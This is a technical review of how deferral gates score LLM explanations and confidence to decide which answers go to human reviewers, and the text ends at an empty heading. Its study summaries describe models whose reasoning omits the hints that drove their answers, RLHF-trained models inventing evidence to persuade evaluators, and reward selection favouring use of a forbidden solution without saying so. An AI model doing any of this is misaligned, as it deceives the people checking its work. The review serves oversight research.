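A grounding checker splits an explanation into claims and looks for evidence for each one. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) shows why the checker should record more than "supported" or "unsupported". It gave models a written brief about a place, then split their answers into the smallest separately checkable claims. In one answer, a claim contradicted the brief's count of 79 restaurants. Another gave a number of transit stations, which the brief didn't mention. A third correctly named the neighbourhood, which the brief didn't name either. A strict support check would reject all three claims, including the true one.

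That strictness is more useful for some tasks than others. *FaithRL* (2026) instructs its judge to give a 1 only if the evidence fully supports a piece of reasoning, and to ignore its own general knowledge. This suits a compliance question whose answer must come from a particular law. It would suit a diagnosis less well, because doctors also reason from facts that aren't in the patient's chart.

Rules can replace the judge when the evidence is structured. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) checks evidence identifiers, names, numbers and types of claim against a fixed format. The checks rejected 80.3% of GPT-4o-mini's claims and 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Gupta warns that a claim can fail just by breaking the format, so these are not rates of false statements. A gate that deferred every explanation with a rejected claim could send most cases to review for little benefit.

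Small model-based checkers have other weaknesses. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter checker and categorized its errors. The checker accepted claims because they shared words with the source, failed to combine facts from separate sentences, and mishandled negation and time. It also rejected mostly supported claims because one part lacked explicit evidence. Word-overlap scoring has the first weakness by design, since a sentence with one wrong number can match the source in every other word.

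The checker's verdicts on individual claims must then be combined into one score. Ye and Durrett's rule scores an explanation by its weakest sentence, which makes sense because one false premise can ruin an answer. But longer explanations are more likely to trigger false alarms. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of good claims, independently of each other, an explanation with 20 good claims has a 64% chance of at least one rejection. A gate that uses the weakest claim may therefore defer explanations based more on their length than their quality. Averaging avoids this but can hide a failure in the one claim that matters.

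The checker also needs testing before it is used to decide which cases a human reviews. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which traces numbers in papers by AI research agents back to their evidence, compares its checker with human labels. Precision is the share of certified claims that annotators also found traceable, and recall is the share of traceable claims that the checker certified. Low precision would let bad explanations skip review, while low recall would make reviewers spend time on good ones.

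### Checking the steps

A second model can score validity by checking each step for mistakes. Do and colleagues show the judge only the question and the steps so far, so later steps and the final answer can't affect its verdict. This helped small judges most. Compared with judging the whole solution at once, it raised agreement with human labels of step correctness on school mathematics from 59.2% to 85.6% for Phi-3.5-mini and from 90.3% to 92.7% for GPT-4o.

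Step checkers work well on fairly easy mathematics. A judge in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) found the exact first error in 85 of 100 flawed traces and cleared 97 of 100 clean ones. *VeryTrace* (2026) reports a false accept rate of 9.7% and a false reject rate of 11.4% on school mathematics problems. The number of checks it runs is proportional to the number of steps, so long traces take a lot of compute.

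Results are much worse on harder material. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) cites results from Hard2Verify, a benchmark of open-ended problems, where the best process reward models (models trained to score reasoning steps) reached a balanced F1 of only 0.35 to 0.60 out of 1. In *EngTrace* (2025), which covers engineering problems, a judge's checks of steps and arithmetic had a precision of 0.707 and a recall of 0.603. Conceptual errors were the hardest to find. Of 60 such errors, rule-based checks caught none, and a judge that examined the steps caught 19.

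A real error in a step doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, 231 of the 2,017 traces with a located error (11%) still ended with the right answer, for example because two errors cancelled out. The models often got those problems wrong. Where most answers are right, a larger share of the flagged traces will probably be false alarms for the gate.

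*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) found that a model judge became more lenient when its context contained earlier rounds of checking and repair. Starting every check in a fresh conversation avoids this.

If a trace contains a calculation, it can be tested without a judge. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) treats the trace as a program, changes one quantity, runs the program to predict the new answer, and asks the model the changed question once. For example, a trace might calculate that 12 items at £4 each plus £6 delivery cost £54. For 15 items the program predicts £66, so any other answer from the model is a warning sign. The test misses a wrong formula if the model uses it both times.

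### One rubric for several properties

A judge can also score several properties together. *CoRA* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric with six general criteria, including grounding, coherence and the link to the chosen answer, plus two specific to each subject, such as medical fact correctness and clinical application. The judge sees background information but not the correct answer. It rates the explanation on each criterion, and the ratings are combined into a score from 0 to 1, with a penalty for severe faults.

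The scores can be high even when many answers are wrong. Ministral 3 8B got 65% of a set of medical examination questions right, yet Llama 3.1 70B gave its explanations an average support score of 94.9%. Even if the explanations for every right answer had scored 100%, those for the wrong answers would have averaged at least 85%. Xiong and colleagues designed the rubric to measure support for the chosen answer, not correctness, so a threshold on such a score may catch few errors. They also found that judges disagreed, and they don't consider the score a substitute for human assessment.

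### Stable explanations

Resampling tests whether the answer survives when the model explains the question again. The simplest version is agreement among repeated answers. Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, went further with stable explanations, a method that also judges the explanations themselves. It works on multiple-choice questions in four steps:

1. The model writes N explanations for the question. Becker and Soatto used five.
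2. For each explanation eₙ, the model estimates the probability ρₙ that the explanation follows logically from the question.
3. The model reads the question together with each explanation and assigns a probability to every answer option.
4. The method averages those probabilities, giving more weight to explanations with a higher ρₙ.

For answer a to question q, the confidence is:

p̂(a | q) = Σ ρₙ p(a | q, eₙ) / Σ ρₙ

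Suppose three explanations have ρ values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and lead to probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for answer B. The plain average is 0.60, but the average weighted by ρ is 0.81, because the explanation that leads to a low probability for B gets little weight.

Across five datasets, the method had an average AUROC of 0.800 with GPT-3.5 and 0.859 with GPT-4-turbo. Agreement among repeated answers, the best competing method, scored 0.789 and 0.801, and stated confidence scored only 0.610 and 0.671. Most of the benefit didn't come from judging the explanations. With GPT-3.5, adding the weights raised AUROC by about 0.02 on medical and legal questions and changed it by less than 0.01 on the other three datasets.

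The method takes three calls per explanation, or 15 per question, and needs access to the model's token probabilities. With GPT-3.5, it did slightly worse than agreement on short physics questions, and Becker and Soatto did not test open-ended answers. Stability also does not guarantee correctness. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) measured how often a model reaches the same final answer when it restarts from partway through a trace. Right answers were not always more stable than wrong ones, because models sometimes settled on a wrong answer very early.

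### Reconstructing the question from the trace

Trace inversion starts from the idea that a model sometimes gives a good answer to a different question. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, test for this as follows:

1. The model answers the question and writes a reasoning trace.
2. The model receives only the trace and reconstructs the question it most likely answers.
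3. Three checks compare the reconstructed question with the original. One measures the similarity of their sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). In another, the language model compares their intent, framing and context. The last uses Granite Guardian, a safety model, to decide whether the original question supports the reconstructed one.
4. If at least two checks find a mismatch, the system withholds the answer.

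One question described a grandson and grandfather trying to book a cab, and asked who was not comfortable using the phone. The text didn't contain the answer. The question reconstructed from gpt-oss-120b's trace asked who was more likely to be uncomfortable, which invites a guess based on age. Embedding similarity didn't detect this small change, but Granite Guardian did.

Gourabathina and colleagues compared trace inversion with five other methods, using four models and nine datasets. They measured abstain accuracy, the share of cases in which the system either withheld a wrong answer or gave a right one. Trace inversion did best in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 8.7 percentage points over the strongest competitor. For gpt-oss-120b, it averaged 0.762 across the datasets, compared with 0.648 for the best competing method and 0.587 for stated confidence. The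 advantage was largest on datasets that included unanswerable questions.

A vote combining the three checks averaged 0.732 across all models, compared with 0.686 to 0.704 for any single check. On mathematics and knowledge questions, however, embedding similarity alone scored higher than the vote (0.842 against 0.807). A team working on such questions could skip the other two checks and save a model call.

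It is hard to tell from these figures how well a gate would perform. A system that never withholds anything has an abstain accuracy equal to the model's ordinary accuracy, so easy datasets produce high scores. The comparison also doesn't hold coverage equal. A majority vote gives only a yes or no, so there is no threshold to adjust when reviewers have more or less time. Embedding similarity could provide a graded score instead.

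Trace inversion is also unlikely to catch an answer that addresses the right question but gets a fact wrong. In the Saudi example, the question reconstructed from the trace would probably match the one the compliance officer asked.

### What to score first

For a task based on source documents, grounding should come first. A program can look up citations, names and numbers with little computation, and a model can check the remaining claims against the relevant passages. Coherence adds little here, particularly if the model writes its justification after the answer.

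Validity is the first thing to check in a calculation. Running the arithmetic in code is cheaper and more reliable than using a model judge, but the inputs still need a grounding check. A model judge is most useful for checking the set-up, such as the choice of formula, because rules can't detect conceptual errors.

Explanations of open judgements are harder to score because there may be no source passage or calculation to check them against. The most promising approach is to learn from past cases. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 to label what teachers were doing in classroom transcripts and give short reasons. A simple classifier trained on the words in those reasons, without access to the transcripts, predicted whether each label was correct with an F1 score of 0.83 (F1 combines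 precision and recall).

That score may be too high. Ahtisham and colleagues split the 30,300 labels at random, so reasons from different models about the same remark could appear in both the training and test data. The classifier may also have learned which labels are often wrong, since the reasons tend to reveal the label. A team copying this method should keep all the reasons about one case in the same set. A team with no labelled cases yet would be safer starting with agreement among repeated answers than with a general rubric, under which wrong answers can score almost as highly as right ones.

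## Whether the explanation reports what produced the answer

Checks of grounding, coherence and validity assess an explanation as written. They don't test whether it reports what produced the answer, but a gate may work without that test. In the Saudi example, a program that looks up the model's article will find no 72-hour deadline there, whatever led the model to pick it. If wrong answers tend to come with explanations that fail these checks, an explanation score can predict errors even when the model made up every explanation after answering.

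The case against this is that a fluent model can write good reasons for almost any answer. Suppose a doctor suggests the wrong diagnosis in the prompt and the model goes along with it. Its explanation is grounded and coherent, because it lists symptoms that are in the patient's chart and fit the diagnosis. But the model could have written an equally good explanation for the right diagnosis, so a high score for the explanation is no evidence that the answer is right.

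*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 14 AI judges and 180 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. Each judge assessed a proposed answer with and without a supporting explanation. On average, adding a plain justification cut the share of wrong answers that judges rejected from 42.4% to 29.7%, and the share of right answers they rejected from 23.3% to 12.6%. The judges became more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, with no clear average change in their ability to tell them apart.

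A gate that sent a human every answer the average judge rejected would catch about 41 of 96 errors without justifications and about 29 with them. A stricter threshold could restore that number, but the team would have gained little from showing the judge explanations. Judges differ, so a team should test its own with and without explanations. With justifications, GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more of the wrong answers (38.5%, up from 28.1%) and fewer of the right ones, although it became too accepting on a second dataset.

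The danger from persuasive text is greatest for checks that rest on a judge's overall impression. Looking up a citation remains useful because a model can't change what a statute contains. But a lookup will miss an explanation that includes only the true facts that favour its answer.

Scoring faithfulness itself looks less promising as a way to find errors. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that less faithful answers tended to be more uncertain, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.88 for one component of its measure, but it found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness across models and datasets. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that metrics for detecting unfaithful reasoning fail in cases where models are wrong, which are the cases a gate should send to a human.

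Faithfulness still matters because a check of the explanation can examine only the reasons the model states. If the answer was determined by something the model never mentions, even a perfect check of those reasons will miss it.

### Planting a hint

Researchers use hint tests to look for these unstated causes. A researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint pointing to one option, such as a note that an expert favours B. The researcher then takes the cases where the hint changed the model's answer and counts how many of the explanations mention the hint.

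Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Suggested answers and other biasing features in the prompt changed models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention these features. Chen, Benton and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful traces, which left out the hint, were longer than the faithful ones, so a long trace can still be incomplete.

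*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which recounts these results, tested the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The average was 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which suggest that someone favours a particular answer. This type matters most for a gate because users often include their own opinion in a question.

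The higher rates don't necessarily mean that newer models are more faithful. Young had earlier used three methods to classify acknowledgements in the same 10,276 cases, and the faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, agreement between two of the methods was barely above chance.

Even a reliable acknowledgement rate wouldn't show which answers to defer. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. In a case like that, a gate that deferred answers whose explanations omitted a hint would mostly send reviewers answers that the hint had improved.

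A team can apply the method more directly by removing the suspected influence and asking again. In the diagnosis example, the team would delete the doctor's suggestion from the prompt. If the model then gives a different diagnosis, the suggestion probably determined the first one, whatever the explanation contains. This takes one extra call and doesn't require anyone to judge the explanation, but it only tests for influences that the team thinks to remove.

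### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Another kind of test changes the reasoning instead of the question. Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), truncated, paraphrased and inserted mistakes into Claude models' reasoning traces, then checked whether the answers changed. If a model gives the same answer after someone has corrupted its reasoning, the reasoning probably did little to produce that answer. They found that the trace's influence on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

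Some later tests of this kind changed the stated answer along with the reasoning. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, points out that worked solutions in common mathematics benchmarks end with a line such as "The answer is 24", so corrupting the last third of a solution usually changes that line too. For Qwen 2.5-3B, this corruption lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the answer line from the same 300 problems and kept all the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Most of the model's apparent sensitivity to late reasoning steps was therefore sensitivity to the answer line.

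Garcia also left the reasoning correct and changed only the final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and 1% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. These experiments don't establish whether Lanham and colleagues' results have the same problem. But they suggest that gates using a small model to check coherence should remove the final answer from the trace before asking the model what follows from it. Otherwise the model may just copy the answer and report a match.

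Researchers can also stop a model partway through its trace and measure how likely it is to give its eventual answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) used this method on large reasoning models and found that they often reach a point after which that probability hardly changes, even though the rest of the trace still contains hedging and rechecking. Stopping there shortened the trace by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

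Text after that point might still be useful to a gate, because in Yoon and colleagues' experiment backtracking improved stated confidence even though it barely affected accuracy. But a gate shouldn't treat every "wait, let me check" as a sign of doubt, because the model's answer may already be fixed.

### Comparing the text with internal activations

A researcher with access to a model's weights can compare its text with its activations, the numbers that make up its internal state. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from those numbers. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested how well probes could predict a model's eventual answer, compared with language models that read only the trace. It found stretches in which a probe could already decode an answer the model held with strong confidence, while the ongoing trace did not reveal it.

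Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether a model's activations reveal an error that its stated confidence does not reflect. They took arithmetic problems with two to four steps, replaced one of the model's earlier results with a wrong value, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10, and had the model continue from there. Across five model versions with 3 to 8 billion parameters, a probe on the activations separated corrupted from clean inputs with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Stated confidence collapsed to two extreme values, and answers were wrong about equally often at both.

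Using the probe instead would have done little to help a gate choose which cases to review. Among the corrupted problems, the probe did no better than chance at predicting which ones the models would get wrong because of the corruption (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). Knowing that an input was corrupted wouldn't have helped much either, because the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems and did only 4 to 8 points worse on the corrupted ones. A program that redid the arithmetic could have found the planted errors without access to activations.

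Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had better results with trivia questions. They asked Gemma 3 27B whether each of its answers was correct. It judged 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones to be correct. A probe reading the activations just after the answer predicted which wrong answers the model would reject, with an AUROC of 0.958. The best combination of stated confidence and other observable signals reached 0.715.

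The internal state therefore contained an assessment that stated confidence only partly conveyed, which fits Miao and Ungar's finding of separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence. However, the probe predicted the model's own verdict, and that verdict missed two-thirds of the errors. A team without access to activations can get the verdict by asking the model for it. With Gemma's accuracy of 75.5%, deferring every answer the model rejected would send about 9% of answers to review. Roughly five in six of those would be wrong, but so would about 18% of the accepted answers.

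### Whether expressed confidence matches internal uncertainty

Confidence can be unfaithful in the same way as an explanation. A model may write that a step "must" hold when its probabilities are split between several possibilities. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, measured this gap at each step s of a trace:

F(s) = 1 − |D(s) − C(s)|

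D is decisiveness, a judge model's rating of how certain the wording sounds, and C is an estimate of the evaluated model's internal confidence. Both run from 0 to 1. If a step sounds 90% certain and the estimated internal confidence is 60%, its faithfulness is 0.7. A trace's score is the average faithfulness of its steps.

The difficulty is that nobody can observe C directly, so the researchers estimated it in three ways:

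- Token probabilities: how strongly the model favours its leading candidates for the next token (a word or part of a word).
- Hidden states: token probabilities within a step, weighted using the model's activations and combined with the confidence of earlier steps.
- Resampling: how many of ten new continuations from the same point agree with the original step.

The estimates disagreed about the same traces. Decisiveness had an average rank correlation across traces of 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities but only 0.10 with the one from resampling. A trace can therefore look faithful or unfaithful depending on the estimator, and so the results of a gate that measures the gap between wording and internal confidence also depend on that choice. Resampling also needed up to 200 extra continuations per trace, because the researchers tested up to 20 steps in each.

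Reasoning training worsened the match between how decisive a model's answers sounded and how confident it was internally. Gani and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained on long reasoning traces. On graduate-level questions, decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while internal confidence estimated from hidden states rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. Prompting for more faithful expressions of uncertainty raised accuracy but left faithfulness almost unchanged.

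Confidence can be faithful without being accurate. QwQ-32B answered 87% of a set of olympiad problems correctly, but only 11% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Its faithfulness scores on the two sets differed by less than 0.07 with every estimator. A model can faithfully express strong confidence in a wrong answer, and a gate that only checked for a mismatch would accept that answer.

Another problem is that hedging words change meaning between tasks. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, calculated the average internal confidence behind each phrase, such as "I think", for 13 models on 11 datasets. When they used GPT-5's averages from one dataset to predict its confidence in new sentences, the average error was 0.11 on the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets.

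Models seemed to rank phrases in a fairly stable order across datasets, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge, the correlation between Qwen3-32B's rankings on different datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A gate that uses wording should probably first check whether the model hedged at all. If the gate scores "probably" and "possibly" differently, it needs labelled examples from the task to set those scores.

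### How training can erode the signal

An explanation score works only if explanations of right answers differ from explanations of wrong ones. Training that rewards persuasive explanations can remove that difference.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. In practice, the reward comes from a second model, called a reward model, which learns to imitate people's ratings. Llama-2-7B read long passages, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

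After training, evaluators approved the model's answers more often, but its accuracy barely improved. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one based on general user preferences. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent arguments for false conclusions. A coherence check would be a poor defence against this, though a grounding check could still catch the invented evidence.

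That experiment used a small model and evaluators with little time, but the effect can also occur without further training. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B maths problems with a "math book" containing the solution, and told it not to use the solution. They then had a reward model pick the best of up to 16 responses. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that mentioned using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The reward model gave higher scores to correct answers and lower scores to responses that mentioned using the book, so it selected responses that used the solution without saying so.

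Here too, hidden influences produced right answers. In practice, the cue might be an outdated record or a user's mistaken guess, and the same selection would then favour wrong answers with explanations that don't mention the cue. That may be why faithfulness has no consistent link with correctness. Ferreira and colleagues reduced the problem by also giving the reward model information about whether the answer changed when they removed the cue.

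A team that generates several responses and picks the one its judge scores highest should not use the same judge to decide whether a human should review it. Every response that reaches that check will already have scored well with the judge, including the wrong ones.

Even rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its explanations less useful. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model this way on school mathematics. It became more accurate, but people with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging its work. Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints for reward, its traces mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

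Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. It runs in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The prover takes one of two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns rewards for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns rewards for convincing solutions that are wrong.
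3. The next verifier trains on the new solutions, including the convincing wrong ones.

Over successive rounds of training, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. They became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The method also reduced accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided most of that loss by having one model solve the problem and a translator rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check, while keeping the same answer. In their experiment, the solver got 57.0% of the problems right and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game.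 They haven't tested whether people find the translations easier to check.

Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer, even if it doesn't report how the solver found that answer. A translation that is unfaithful in the usual sense can still help decide when a human should review, as long as wrong answers are harder to translate into convincing solutions than right ones. Kim and Lee train for this difference, but doing so requires problems with known answers, which are easier to find in mathematics than in law or medicine.

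### Summaries in place of traces

Many providers don't show the full trace. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between services that show the trace, a summary of it, or neither. A summary can help someone check an answer, but it can't establish what happened in the steps it leaves out. For example, if a summary gives a dose and the patient's weight used to calculate it, a gate can check both against the chart and redo the calculation. But the gate can't detect whether the model tried two other weights first, or switched to this one because a user objected.

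Hint tests give some idea of how much can disappear. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for references to the hint in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer:

| | Answer text mentions the hint | Answer text omits it |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Trace omits it** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read both the trace and the answer would find the hint in 88.2% of cases, compared with 32.9% for someone who read only the answer. These figures come from keyword searches, so they also count traces that repeated the hint without relying on it. The figures for answer text apply more directly to a team that sees no trace at all and has to rely on the justification in the response than to a team that sees a provider's summary of the trace, which might keep some of what the answer leaves out.

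Summaries also make it harder to interpret a score. A missing step could be a gap in the reasoning or something the summariser cut, so a validity check that penalises gaps may send sound answers to human review. Summaries may also omit hedging that was in the trace, and scores based on hedging are weaker on summaries. Yu and colleagues recommend recording a claim as "unknown" when the available evidence can't settle it, and not treating that as a favourable result. For a gate, this means keeping "unknown" separate from "passed" and "failed", then using labelled cases to find out how often answers with unknown steps are wrong.

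A provider can also change what the summary or trace includes without affecting accuracy much. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that training models to write shorter traces can remove cues that monitors rely on, with little loss of accuracy. A team that tracks only accuracy after a model update could miss the change, so it should also retest how well the explanation score separates right answers from wrong ones.

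## Combining the two signals into one rule

A deferral gate has to make one decision about each answer, so a team with a confidence score and an explanation score needs a rule that combines them. Let C be the stated confidence and Q the explanation score, both between 0 and 1, with higher values better. Four simple rules are available:

- **Gap rule:** defer when C − Q is large, meaning that the model is more confident than its explanation justifies.
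- **Either-signal rule:** defer when C is below one threshold or Q is below another.
- **Weighted sum:** multiply each score by a fixed weight, add the results and defer low totals.
- **Fitted combination:** use labelled cases to learn how both scores relate to correctness, then defer the answers least likely to be correct.

The rules can disagree sharply. Here are four hypothetical answers, with probabilities from an invented fitted model:

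| Answer | C | Q | Gap (C − Q) | Equal-weight average | Fitted probability of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, good explanation | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.925 | 93% |
| Confident, poor explanation | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.625 | 68% |
| Unconfident, good explanation | 0.35 | 0.90 | −0.55 | 0.625 | 68% |
| Unconfident, poor explanation | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.325 | 26% |

The first and last answers have the same gap, so the gap rule treats them alike, although one is very likely right and the other is probably wrong.

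### Why the gap rule gets confidence backwards

The usual fitted combination is logistic regression, which works with log-odds. If an answer has probability P of being correct, its odds are P/(1 − P), and the logarithm of the odds is called the logit. A probability of 80% gives odds of 4 and a logit of about 1.39. The model is:

logit P(correct) = a + bC + dQ

The weights b and d measure how much each score raises the log-odds, and a is a constant. The probabilities in the table come from a = −3, b = 3 and d = 3. Because a is the same for every answer and the log-odds rise with the probability, sorting answers by bC + dQ gives the same order as sorting by P(correct).

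Reviewing the answers with the lowest P(correct) first catches the most errors on average. If reviewers have time for 100 answers, the expected number of errors among them is the sum of their error probabilities. Swapping a queued answer for an accepted one with a higher error probability always increases that sum. McIntosh and Pepe (2002), in *Combining several screening tests*, proved the equivalent result for medical tests: ranking patients by their probability of disease, given all the test results, finds the most cases at every false-positive rate. They also showed that regression can supply the weights for combining the tests, at least in large samples.

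The gap rule accepts answers with a low C − Q, or equivalently a high Q − C, so it sets b = −1 and d = 1 in the formula. The sign on the explanation score is right, but the sign on confidence is wrong if b is really positive. In that case, when two answers have equally poor explanations, the rule defers the more confident one first, even though it is more likely to be right.

### A worked example

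Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 128 of them wrong, and a team sorts them into four groups:

| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | 700 answers, 28 wrong (4%) | 100 answers, 30 wrong (30%) |
| **Low confidence** | 100 answers, 20 wrong (20%) | 100 answers, 50 wrong (50%) |

We assume reviewers fix every error they see, so errors remain only in the accepted answers. The last column below gives the selective risk of a confidence gate that reviews the same number of answers and breaks ties in confidence at random.

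| Rule | Reviews | Errors caught | Selective risk | Confidence alone, same reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence only | 200 | 70 | 7.25% | 7.25% |
| Gap rule | 100 | 30 | 10.9% | 10.3% |
| Either-signal rule | 300 | 100 | 4.0% | 7.25% |
| Fitted combination | 100 | 50 | 8.7% | 10.3% |
| Fitted combination | 200 | 80 | 6.0% | 7.25% |

The gap rule sends the 100 confident answers with poor explanations to a human reviewer, which catches 30 errors. Reviewing a random 100 of the 200 low-confidence answers would catch 35. The gap rule also accepts the low-confidence answers with poor explanations, half of which are wrong, because their confidence matches their explanation quality.

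Using the absolute gap, as Gani and colleagues did to measure faithfulness, doesn't solve this. In this example, deferring every mismatch in either direction would take 200 reviews and catch 50 errors, while deferring the 200 low-confidence answers would catch 70.

The either-signal rule catches 100 errors with 300 reviews. A confidence gate with the same 300 reviews would have to choose the last 100 at random from the high-confidence answers, which would add only about seven errors to the 70 it had already found. Its selective risk would stay at 7.25%, so the extra reviews don't explain the either-signal rule's advantage.

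The idea behind the gap rule is therefore partly right. Confident answers with poor explanations deserve attention, because they are wrong far more often than confident answers with good ones. The mistake is to review them instead of low-confidence answers, when both need review.

With 300 reviews, the fitted combination picks the same answers as the either-signal rule, but it also ranks them, which an either-signal rule with fixed thresholds does not. If reviewers only have time for 200, the combination drops the low-confidence answers with good explanations, which have the lowest error rate of the three deferred groups.

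Now suppose the same model states high confidence in every answer. It gives 800 answers with good explanations, 48 of them wrong, and 200 with poor explanations, 80 of them wrong. Reviewing the 200 poorly explained answers catches 80 errors and leaves a selective risk of 6.0%. Choosing 200 answers by confidence would amount to choosing them at random, which catches about 26 errors and leaves a risk of 12.8%.

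With 200 reviews, using the explanation score therefore catches about 54 more errors in the second example but only 10 more in the first. The score helps most when many answers share the same high confidence and the quality of their explanations still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. It also helps more when reviewers have time left after checking every low-confidence answer.

The gap rule works well in the second example. When C is the same for every answer, C − Q depends only on Q, so the rule ranks answers only by their explanations. A team that tries the gap rule on a model with nearly constant confidence may get good results and wrongly attribute them to the subtraction.

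### An exception and how to test for it

The gap rule uses confidence correctly only if, among answers with the same explanation score, the more confident ones are wrong more often. This could happen on questions like the one about the Saudi deadline. A model might answer correctly but hesitantly that the Law sets no deadline, without citing anything, or it might confidently state a deadline and cite an article that doesn't contain it. Both answers would get a poor grounding score, but only the confident one would be wrong.

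The closest evidence comes from *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026), which sorted 100 reasoning traces from an arithmetic task by whether the model became confident gradually or too early. Reasoning shortcuts appeared in 37.3% of the traces with premature confidence and in 11.8% of the others, but the second figure represents only two of 17 traces. The comparison also links the timing of confidence to flawed reasoning, whereas the gap rule needs evidence that, among equally flawed explanations, higher confidence goes with more wrong answers.

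A team can test for the exception by adding an interaction term, which lets the effect of confidence depend on the explanation score:

logit P(correct) = a + bC + dQ + eCQ

The effect of confidence is now b + eQ. The test has four steps:

1. Divide the labelled cases into a set for fitting and a held-out set, keeping related cases together.
2. Fit one model with the interaction term and one without it.
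3. On the held-out cases, compare how many errors each model catches at the coverage the team plans to use.
4. If the interaction model does better, check whether b + eQ is negative at low values of Q.

The last step is necessary because an interaction alone doesn't justify the gap rule. In the first worked example, coding high confidence and good explanations as 1 and the alternatives as 0 gives a = 0, b = 0.85, d = 1.39 and e = 0.94. The effect of confidence is 0.85 when the explanation is poor and 1.79 when it is good. The interaction is large, but higher confidence still means fewer errors in both cases.

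Even if the effect of confidence is negative for poor explanations, the team should use the interaction model rather than the raw gap. Confidence may still be a good sign among well-explained answers, and the gap rule would treat it as a bad sign there too. The estimate for poor explanations will also be unreliable if the labelled set has few of them, as the premature-confidence study illustrates.

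### How much the signals overlap

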